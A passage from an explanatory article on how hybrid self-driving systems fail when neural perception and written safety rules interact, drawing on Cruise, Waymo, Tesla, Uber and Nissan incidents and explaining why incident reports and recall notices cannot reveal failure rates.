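| The rule acts correctly on a wrong perception | Cruise's pull-over, Waymo's school buses | It could misjudge the scene and drive on, but not through a programmed manoeuvre |
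| The check stays silent | The crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation | It could cause the same crash, but without a check that drivers might rely on |
| The check fires without cause | Nissan's emergency brake, Tesla's 2021 recall | It could brake for an imaginary obstacle, but no separate brake could overrule it when it was right |

The pole belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on how Waymo computes the damage score. Tesla's 2021 recall fits two rows because wrong perception made the brake fire without cause. A passport checker that rejects a photo because it misclassifies open eyes as closed also fires without cause.

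When engineers repair a hybrid system, where the error originated matters more than how it is labeled. They can replay the incident twice in a simulator, once with the perception corrected and once with the rule changed. If only the corrected perception prevents the harm, changing the rule won't help. If either change prevents it, as may have been true for Uber, engineers should make both changes, because the next incident may involve only one of the two faults.

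Residual hazard and availability cost account for missed alarms and false alarms, but not for the other failures. Uber's software changed the information used for prediction, and Cruise's started a manoeuvre. Counting how often the software accepted or refused a network's answer would have missed both faults, because neither was simply an acceptance or a refusal.

A network trained end to end to drive could have produced most of the same outcomes. It might lose track of a pedestrian who was briefly hidden, or keep moving after a collision because its training data contained almost no collisions. But the written rules made some faults easier to find and correct. Uber's engineers could identify the step that discarded the tracking history and change it.

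### Why incident reports can't give rates

A prevented collision usually leaves nothing to investigate. Suppose one emergency braking rule prevents 50 collisions a year and causes one, while another prevents none and also causes one. Each produces one incident report a year, so the useful rule and the harmful one look alike in the reports. Cruise's wheel-slip check appears in the public record only because it acted during an accident that was already serious.

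The records are incomplete even for crashes. NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. A filing that shows only that the software was engaged isn't enough to answer any of the four questions about the network, the rule and the fallback.

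Recall notices may also leave it unclear which kind of failure occurred. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into motorway construction zones. The company says the cars wrongly prioritised other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The first problem would require a different rule and the second would require better perception, but the notice doesn't show how often each occurred.
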